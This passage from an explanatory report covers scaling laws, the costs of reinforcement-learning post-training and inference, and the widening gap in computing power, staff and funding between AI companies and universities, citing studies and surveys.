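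DeepMind then tested the new rule. It had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It now used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed much less compute to run. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large, though it rests on only two runs at that scale. Chinchilla's larger training set may also have included more of the test material.

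The fitted constants were less reliable than the rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The formula fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. Rounding caused part of the error, since DeepMind's paper gave b as 0.28 while its source files had 0.2849. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. With the constants that Besiroglu's team fitted, the first two losses in the table become 2.53 and 2.13, and the best ratio is around 20, in line with the one DeepMind used.

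Many developers now deliberately exceed that ratio. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. Reaching a given loss with a smaller model trained for longer costs more, but the model is then cheaper to run.

The formula also gets less accurate the further it extrapolates, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows on Hoffmann's own data. More careful forecasts do better. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Marin, a project that builds models in the open, forecast the losses of seven large runs from much smaller ones with an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.149 for a plain Chinchilla fit.

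### One model for many tasks

Lower loss was valuable mainly because one model could do many different things. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on about 150 tasks, from high-school chemistry to recognizing dark humour, without building a separate system for each.

A general model spreads the cost of training over many tasks. If a model cost $50 million to train and people used it for 1,000 tasks, training would cost $50,000 per task, and adding another task would cost almost nothing. Someone who builds a system for a single task has to justify the cost of labelling, design and testing by that task alone. And when a company lowers the loss of its general model, performance tends to improve on many tasks at once, including some that nobody at the company has thought about.

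Specialised systems were still more accurate on many benchmarks in 2022. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best specialised system scored 91.4 per cent. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 60.5, Gopher 79.3 and Chinchilla 83.7, so general models had narrowed the gap from 31 points to less than 8 in two years. BoolQ was an unusually favourable case, though. On Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 70.2 and Chinchilla only 74.9, against 91.3 for the best specialised system.

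A university group that needed two years to build a question-answering system would have to compare it with the general model available at the end of those two years rather than the one available at the start. The group could fine-tune the newer model instead, but then much of the system's performance would come from someone else's pretraining.

Small specialised models kept one clear advantage, their lower running cost. By the 2N rule for a forward pass, BERT-Large needs about a five-hundredth of the compute per token that GPT-3 does. A fine-tuned small model can still be the sensible choice for sorting hundreds of millions of posts into a few categories.

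### What the laws do not predict

Scaling laws forecast the average loss over a body of text, but users care about particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how accuracy on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as pretraining loss fell. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On some of the others it fell, or rose and then fell. On the rest it fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that average performance over many tasks can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks levels off or gets worse.

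Small changes to an experiment can also alter the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used several of the same tasks and training texts. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which set the test up differently. On one reading test, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

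The laws are still of some use for tasks. The models in these studies had at most about 7 billion parameters, and some apparent irregularity came from looking at too narrow a range. BoolQ, for instance, showed no trend in the study with the smaller models but did show one over the wider range in the other. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of such work, loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a much larger model will be better overall, but much less confident that it will be better at a particular task, such as summarizing contracts.

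A scaling law also describes only one way of training on one kind of text, so researchers cannot use it to predict what a new method would do. Chinchilla beat Gopher without extra compute, which no one could have predicted from Kaplan's curves. Post-training can also make a model far more useful without lowering its pretraining loss at all. People with good ideas could therefore still contribute, but a company could combine a good idea with scale, and most universities could not.

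### Scaling up reinforcement learning

Since 2024 developers have put much more compute into post-training on problems with checkable answers. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on this stage for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

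Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the share of attempts that solved mathematics problems kept out of training, and fitted

R = R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R₁ is the ceiling, K is the compute needed for half the gain from R₀ to R₁, and s is the steepness of the curve. In a made-up case with R₀ = 0.2, R₁ = 0.6, K = 10,000 GPU-hours and s = 1, the success rate reaches 0.4 after 10,000 hours, 0.5 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000. If the model and the problems stay the same, more compute eventually stops helping.

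In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000. But different methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot. One small fix, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

A university group that tests a new method with a few hundred GPU-hours can't tell from the score alone whether the method will still be ahead at 50,000. Khatri and colleagues predict this by fitting a curve to a shorter run, which takes less compute than a full run but still a lot for a university. They leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the early results make the fit unstable. In one standard test they fit the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, which would take six weeks on a machine with eight of the same GPUs. The whole study took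 more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years on that machine. They write that dependence on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

Some academics have managed studies of this kind. Cheng, Xie and colleagues, mainly at the University of California San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026). They asked how to divide a computing budget between more problems at a time, more attempts at each problem and more rounds of training. They found that as the budget grows, it is better to make more attempts at each problem, up to a limit. The extra attempts make the model more reliable on easy problems and produce rare successes it can learn from on hard ones. The limit depends on the model and the problems, so another group can't simply copy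 it.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models also learned more efficiently during reinforcement learning, although the advantage shrank among the largest. For a given amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

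Nobody has yet found a general scaling law for reinforcement learning. The model produces its own training data, which changes as it learns, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives this as one reason forecasting is harder. The researchers found curves that held up at 100 times the compute, but in two video games and not in language models, and they doubt that every setting has such a law.

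The compute used in a model's final training run has become a poorer guide to the compute needed to develop it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

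### Paying for longer answers

Reasoning models and agents also use far more compute each time they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which smaller models beat larger ones on hard reasoning problems when they used more compute per answer, though the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. A small lab with a few GPUs can study this with a small open-weight model, without pretraining anything.

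Measuring how good the strongest models are is expensive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models released between May 2025 and March 2026 budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than most published tests allow. They also let the models submit repeated answers.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in this study | Average gain, in points |
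|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it was not, and a real user often can't tell it. Even so, a single score at the usual limit may seriously understate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, and they recommend reporting results over a range of budgets.

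Few university groups could follow that advice for long. The institute ran ten attempts at each of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so testing one model could take up to 30 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is $30,000. Asking a model 100 short questions, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost ten cents at the same price.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that a company can spread the cost of training over more users but pays for the compute behind each answer separately. It also notes that the price of any fixed level of ability falls fast. Research therefore gets cheaper for a lab that is content to study what last year's best models could do. But reinforcement learning and longer answers have made research more expensive for a lab that has to compare its results with the current best models or show that a new training method still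 works at scale.

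## The gap in computing power between companies and universities

LISA, a language-analysis system that won a best-paper award at EMNLP in 2018, cost between $52 and $175 to train on rented GPUs. Developing it took about 2,000 times as much computing. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) worked this out from the project's logs in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*.

| | Training jobs | GPU-hours | Cost on rented GPUs | Electricity alone |
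|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the system once | 1 | 120 | $52–175 | $5 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–350,000 | $9,870 |

Developers rarely know which learning rate or layer size will work, so they train a system with many combinations of settings and keep the best. LISA's developers ran 123 of these searches over 172 days, keeping about 60 GPUs busy day and night. That was already more GPUs than most university groups had.

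### Early warnings

Strubell and colleagues also estimated the cost of training models that companies had built. They put a single pretraining run at $3,751 to $12,571 for BERT-Base on rented GPUs, and at $12,902 to $43,008 for GPT-2 on Google's TPU chips. Their largest estimate was for a Google project that used a program to search for a better transformer design and found one that improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 BLEU. On GPUs, the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million and released 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times as much as a car releases in its lifetime, fuel included.

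The comparison with five cars became the best-known result in the paper, but it was wrong. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, including the people who had run the search, estimated that the search's emissions were about 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the program trained every candidate design at full size, when it had used a much smaller version. The team had also assumed ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, whereas Google had used its own TPUs in an efficient one. Strubell's paper also gives a cost of $44,000 to $147,000 for the search on TPUs, but few people quoted that. The correction does not affect the LISA figures, which came from logs.

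Strubell and colleagues' argument about access didn't depend on their carbon estimate. Most of the models whose training costs they estimated came from outside universities. They warned that researchers with good ideas but no access to large-scale computing would have to work on something else, while groups that already had money would get better results and so attract more. They proposed that funders such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) build shared computing centres. Buying the GPUs needed for LISA would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of renting them on demand, and other projects could have used them afterwards.

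Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni made a related argument in "Green AI", also published in 2019. They described the computation needed for a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D the number of training examples and H the number of experiments with different settings. Raising any of the three can improve a score, and they called work that improves scores this way "Red AI". In a sample of 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and a computer-vision conference, a large majority claimed better accuracy and few claimed better efficiency. They wanted researchers to report the number of operations behind each result, so that reviewers could give credit for reaching the same score with fewer operations.

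These papers showed that research was getting expensive but not who was dropping out. "The De-democratization of AI", a 2020 paper by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, examined that question using 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. Since 2012, when neural networks began to win many benchmarks, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 had lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed compared AI with other areas of computer science to estimate what would have happened without the rise of neural networks, and blamed what they called the "compute divide". Their evidence that computing power was the cause was less direct, because it came from the papers' topics rather than from data on hardware.

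### Who builds the large models

Academics used to build most of the large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines some 650 notable models and identifies those in the top quarter of their period by training compute. Academic labs built about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers accounted for 81 per cent. The paper counts a model as notable if it was highly cited, historically important or better than anything before it. It excludes models that qualified only through wide use, because that criterion would favour companies, which have customers.

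The gap was widest for language models and other models that learn from unlabelled data. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest such model from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences with the help of a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its training still used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the largest company model.

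Besiroglu and colleagues then asked whether academics had moved away from the subjects where compute mattered most. They counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The fall was 2.43 per cent for NLP and 2.76 per cent for language modelling.

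This correlation is suggestive, but the words measure how much people write about scale, which isn't quite the same as how much compute they use. Translation and language modelling also became commercially valuable in those years, so companies would probably have published more on them even if GPUs had been free. The academic-only share can also fall while academics publish more papers than ever, if company output grows faster or more professors write with company co-authors. The paper also acknowledges that some academics may not want large computers, since a small gain in a well-explored area is worth more to a company than to a professor looking for something new.

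In papers at NeurIPS in 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. Around 30 per cent of these company teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academics. A well-funded university could therefore match the hardware of most company teams, but not that of the very large projects.

In more recent counts, universities built almost none of the notable models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 95 for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6 per cent), companies and universities built five together, and academia alone built one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that academia alone built none in 2024. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and one way to qualify is to be among the best at something, so a clever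 small model that sets no record can easily be left out. The list is therefore a poor guide to who is doing good research, though a fair one to who builds the strongest models.

### What academics have

Until 2024 nobody had asked academics in much detail which GPUs they could use and for how long. A small lab might share a cluster of a hundred GPUs with the rest of its university and still wait days for four of them. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues ran a survey from Brown University that asked about individual projects rather than whole departments. It circulated for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60 per cent of them doctoral students.

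The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-off respondents could keep four for weeks, or get 8 to 16 for days. The most common types were these:

| GPU | Memory | Rated speed, in operations per second | Price in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, made for desktop computers | 24 GB | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ | $1,300 |
| A6000, made for workstations | 48 GB | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | $4,800 |
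| A100, made for data centres | 80 GB | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | $19,000 |

Only 10 per cent had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre chip, which cost $30,000 and was rated at more than twice the speed of the A100.

85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so they could not make up the shortage by renting. Renting may not have helped much anyway, since a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But a group that buys a machine has to find the $200,000 all at once, and if the university buys it for everyone, the group has to wait its turn. One respondent reported waits of two or three days, and another said they got much longer before conference deadlines. At 41 per cent of respondents' institutions, a single job could not run across several machines, so it was limited to the GPUs in one machine, usually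 eight at most.

Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Between 70 and 80 per cent used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running finished models or training small ones. Only 17 per cent pretrained models, all with under a billion parameters.

The percentages are rough because they come from 50 self-selected replies. People unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to respond, though people with no GPUs may not have seen the survey. The survey is also more than two years old, so some of the respondents' clusters probably have newer chips by now.

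### What four GPUs can pretrain

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested this kind of hardware by working out how long it would take to train published models on one to eight GPUs. They kept every training setting from the original reports. For language, they relied mainly on Pythia, a family of fully open models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, each pretrained on about 300 billion tokens.

Memory is often the first obstacle. During training, a GPU has to hold the parameters, the planned change to each one and some running averages that steady those changes, which usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model needs 110 gigabytes, but the largest GPU in the study has 80. With standard software, 9 of the 20 combinations of Pythia model and multi-GPU machine would not run.

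Three common ways to save memory are to discard intermediate results and recompute them later, split the stored numbers among the GPUs, or move some of them to the computer's ordinary memory. Each takes extra time, but the freed memory lets the GPU process more text at once, which can more than make up for the delay. The best combination is hard to guess. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as the median one and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. After a search that took a few hours per machine, all 20 combinations ran, and the training time for the one-billion-parameter Pythia on four A100s fell from 41 days to 18.

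These are the best times, in days, for one pretraining run:

| Pythia model | 4 RTX 3090s | 8 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 19 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 177 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 1,250 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A group with four A100s, which cost about $85,000 including the server, could pretrain a billion-parameter model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. EleutherAI had trained the same model on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. The paper's title comes from a starker choice for this model, between four H100s, which cost about $130,000 and take 8 days, and two RTX 3090s, which cost $4,000 and take 108 days.

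Some of these times look too short. The researchers extrapolated them from three timed training steps. By their own figures, the billion-parameter model takes 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, so four A100s would have to average 98 per cent of their rated speed to finish in the estimated 18 days. EleutherAI's run reached about 37 per cent. Eight RTX 3090s would need nearly 39 days even at full rated speed, but the table lists 30. Either the operation count is too high or the times are too short, and a lab planning a real run should allow more time.

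Even so, the study is good evidence that academics can pretrain models, contrary to a common assumption. With four good GPUs and enough time, a doctoral student can train two models with a billion parameters each, differing in one respect, and compare them. The limit on model size is not much higher. Khandelwal and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion parameters because a model of that size already took a month on the best machine they considered academic.

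### Ten months or three days

Pythia's 300 billion tokens are also few by recent standards. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of the smallest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023. The rule C = 6ND gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a little over half the H100's rated speed in the Brown study, the run takes about 58,000 GPU-hours. That is ten months on eight GPUs, or under three days on a thousand.

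The university group pays no more for the computation than the company does, and if it already owns the machine it may pay less. But the group gets one result a year, and nobody else can use the machine during the run. If the run goes wrong in the seventh month because of a bad batch of data, the student may have to start again. A company that loses a three-day run can fix the data and repeat it the same week.

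The difference grows when the research question requires comparing models. To test whether legal text in the training data helps a model summarize contracts, a researcher should ideally train three models with the text and three without, from different random starting points, in case one result is luck. Those six runs would take five years on eight GPUs and about 15 days on a thousand. Most academics would use a much smaller model and hope that the result carries over, or not do the experiment.

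The field then learns more slowly why its methods work. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, in 2021, researchers credited its success largely to its training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image to its caption. About three years later, more careful experiments found that the objective had contributed less than they had thought. By then, other groups had built on the first explanation.

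### The largest clusters

Some universities have far more than eight GPUs. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, runs one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. It has 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 newer H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). For comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis started up in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, and companies have built larger ones since.

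At the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU, three of the training runs described earlier would take roughly this long:

| Training run | 8 GPUs | Harvard's 1,144 | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 years | 8 days | 2 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 360 years | 2.5 years | 10 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5,000 years | 35 years | 5 months |

The table overstates the computing power of both clusters, because some of Harvard's GPUs are older and slower than an H100, and 100,000 chips working on one job lose time waiting for each other. But it gives a fair idea of the gap. Harvard, one of the best-equipped universities in the world, could reproduce the largest language model of 2020 in about a week if all other work on its cluster stopped, but it could not reproduce the leading models of 2025.

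In practice, other people would be using the cluster too. The Kempner's usual rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, which several people may share, to 96. With 16 GPUs, the 7-billion-parameter run above would take five months. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs at the university was "essentially infinite". In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, open to the whole university. Sabatini hoped it would allow projects that occupy many GPUs for months, a kind of work he said had been largely absent from academia.

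Epoch AI estimated that the final training run cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, figures that earlier editions of Stanford's AI Index published. Later runs such as Grok 4's probably cost several hundred million dollars. These are outside estimates, and the full cost of developing each model was higher.

Companies are also adding capacity faster than a university can plan a purchase. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s and has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Harvard's cluster is about one fifteen-thousandth of that. At that growth rate, Harvard's share would fall even if it doubled its capacity in a year.

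Harvard is also far from a typical university. Allen and Taufer report that the best-funded tenth of US computing departments with doctoral programmes each spent at least $45.5 million on research in the latest survey, up from $28.5 million a year earlier, while spending at the lower end hardly changed. They also found that, among 146 research-intensive universities, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research in states that have historically received little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. One respondent to the Brown survey, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Such researchers can use public computers to fill part of the gap, but they have to compete for time on them.

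### Paying for agents

Since 2025, a second gap has opened in the use of AI agents for research. An agent can write the code for an experiment, start it, watch for errors and draft a summary of the results. A researcher can run several agents at once and pays for every token they produce.

The clearest figures come from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

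At $2,400 a day, an OpenAI researcher's use of agents costs $600,000 over 250 working days. In 104 working days, it costs as much as an eight-H100 machine, about $250,000. A professor and five doctoral students who all worked this way would need $3.6 million a year for agents alone. The median research-intensive university in one of the less-funded states could cover ten people if it spent its whole computing research budget on agents.

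The dollar figures overstate what the tokens cost OpenAI, because they use the prices customers pay, and the company generates the tokens itself. A university would pay close to those prices, though, so they are the right ones for judging what academics can afford. The figures also measure use rather than benefit, and a researcher who doesn't see the bill has little reason to stop an agent that is making no progress.

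OpenAI found that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involved in serving models to users. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its agents are useful, and its own staff chose which tasks to give them. The agents might be more or less useful to a student comparing annotation schemes for Hindi.

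An academic without a large budget for agents can still use them sparingly, and companies give some access away. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its leading models through 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). This is a real help to a student who was paying for a subscription out of a stipend. But it can't come close to what OpenAI's own staff use, because at $2,400 a day each, 100,000 people would use $240 million of computing every day.

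## How academic research came to depend on companies' people, money and models

University groups now get many things from companies, including free access from OpenAI. Companies also give grants to professors, take doctoral students as interns and build nearly all the pretrained models that academics use. At the same time, they hire many of the people universities train.

### Where new PhDs and professors go

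In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Company hiring of AI professors had also risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of computer-science research faculty grew far more slowly. The article gives the hiring figures only relative to 2006, so they don't show how many professors left or what share of the faculty they made up.

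*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index on where new AI PhDs went. In 2011, 40.9 per cent went to companies and 41.6 per cent stayed in academia. In 2022, 70.7 per cent went to companies and 20.0 per cent stayed. Universities may have kept more people than these shares suggest, because the number of graduates also changes. If it doubled between 2011 and 2022, about as many people stayed in academia in both years. The figures cover all of AI, not just natural language processing, and end in the year ChatGPT came out.

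Professors seem to be leaving faster in 2026. *Top US professors leave in droves for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants*, an article by Zhang Yaqi on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes a July report by the American technology publication The Information. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had joined Meta that month, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on leave in March. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed a 32-billion-parameter model for the open project Marin. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a healthy cycle in which professors spend time at a company and bring what they learn back to their students, but he expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He thinks it would be hard to give up a company's computers and return to graduate students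 who have very little equipment. The article names only a handful of people and gives no total, so it is weak evidence of how many have left.

Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, decided to stay in academia. In their Lawfare essay *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026), they write that friends and colleagues have left both universities. They call the growing concentration of expertise inside the companies the "Silicon Tower". People there use models months before anyone outside can, and they worry that society will lose the people who know enough to govern the technology. Neither works on NLP, which suggests that the companies now attract researchers from well beyond computer science.

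When a professor leaves for a company, the university also loses a teacher. A professor who supervises five doctoral students at a time, for five years each, trains about 30 over a 30-year career. Ahmed raised this concern about the next generation, as Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an MIT Sloan article about the *Science* paper. The research itself is not necessarily lost, since people at companies wrote and published the transformer and BERT papers. But a company can stop publishing, and several companies that build the strongest models now keep most of the details secret.

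### Grants, internships and joint papers

Governments pay for much academic research, but companies have far more to spend. US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, according to the *Science* article. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019.

The most detailed evidence for NLP comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), which collected 78,187 papers published between 1965 and 2022 from the ACL Anthology. A program searched the authors' affiliations for the names of the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. A paper counted as having an industry presence if at least one author worked for one of these companies.

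By this measure, the share of papers with an industry presence rose from 1.5 per cent in 1995 to 5 per cent in 2017 and 14 per cent in 2022. The share was higher at the main conferences, and at EMNLP it rose from 3 per cent to about a quarter in roughly a decade.

The definition can overstate or understate companies' importance. It includes a paper by nine academics and one Microsoft engineer but excludes a paper written entirely at OpenAI or Hugging Face, because neither company was on the list. The program also misread more affiliations in old scanned papers than in recent ones, so part of the growth since 1995 may come from cleaner text, though that is unlikely to explain the jump after 2017.

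Counting by hand gives a much higher figure. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of 100 main-conference papers from EMNLP 2022 and found that 44 had at least one author from a for-profit company. When they classified each paper by where most of its authors worked, only 23 counted as company papers.

To study money, Abdalla and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, which gave them 701 people. Five of the researchers looked for these authors' CVs and web pages, and they used the results for 681 after some authors withdrew or could not be reached. About 30 per cent worked for a company. Many of the others had received something from one, at least among those who had put the information online:

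| | US | China | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors who had received company funding | 72% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| Students who had held a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% | 74% |

These numbers are high, but they only measure whether there was any contact. The researchers recorded company names but not amounts, so a professor who once won a $5,000 award from Google counts the same as one whose whole lab Google pays for. When another researcher repeated the searches for 20 authors, the two agreed in 85 per cent of cases on whether a person had had a company grant, but in only 54 per cent on the full list of companies, usually because one had missed something the other found. People with many company ties may also be less likely to post their CVs, or more likely if they are proud of those ties.

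CVs also cannot show whether companies influenced research. Suppose a professor gets a grant from Google to work on translation for languages with little written text. She may have planned this work for years, or she may have chosen it because Google was offering money, and her CV would look the same either way. One could learn more by comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out and checking whether their research diverged afterwards. Abdalla and colleagues did not attempt this, and they say they aimed to measure the presence of companies, not to judge it. They recommend a public database of researchers' financial ties to companies, which would at least make such comparisons possible. They did not look at government or military funding, which can also steer research.

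### Company models in academic papers

A professor with no grant or co-authors from a company will probably still use a company's model. In some other fields, universities and companies can divide the work more neatly. Thompson's example, in Eastwood's article, is drug research, where a university can identify a promising target at reasonable cost and a company can then pay for the clinical trials. He said a language model is harder to break into parts. Researchers often need the whole model to test an idea about how it learns or why it makes a certain mistake.

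Aitken and colleagues counted how often this happens. For each of the 100 papers they studied, they noted the pretrained models and datasets it used and the best earlier scores it used for comparison. If a paper worked under a restriction, such as adjusting only a few of a model's parameters, they also noted the unrestricted score that served as an upper limit. If a model started from the parameters of an earlier one, they counted the earlier one too, and so on back to a model trained from scratch. A medical model built on BERT therefore also counted as a use of Google's BERT.

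Of the 100 papers Aitken and colleagues examined, 87 used a pretrained model, including 43 of the 50 written only by academics. In every category, most of the cited works from 2022 had a company author, compared with only 13.3 per cent of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology. Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers rely on company work at over three times the expected rate.

That ratio is too high because its two figures use different definitions. The 13.3 per cent comes from the count by Abdalla and colleagues, which covers only the 100 listed companies and includes small workshops, while the citation figure covers any company and any venue. Since 44 of the 100 EMNLP papers had a company author, it is less surprising that more than half of the works they relied on did too. The count of 87 papers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

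Academics also rely on companies' work for baselines. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson examined who held the best score on 20 AI benchmarks. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020. On a standard test of sentiment classification, academics led 77 per cent of the time until 2017 but not at all from 2020. A student whose reviewers want a comparison with the best earlier result will usually have to compare against a company's system.

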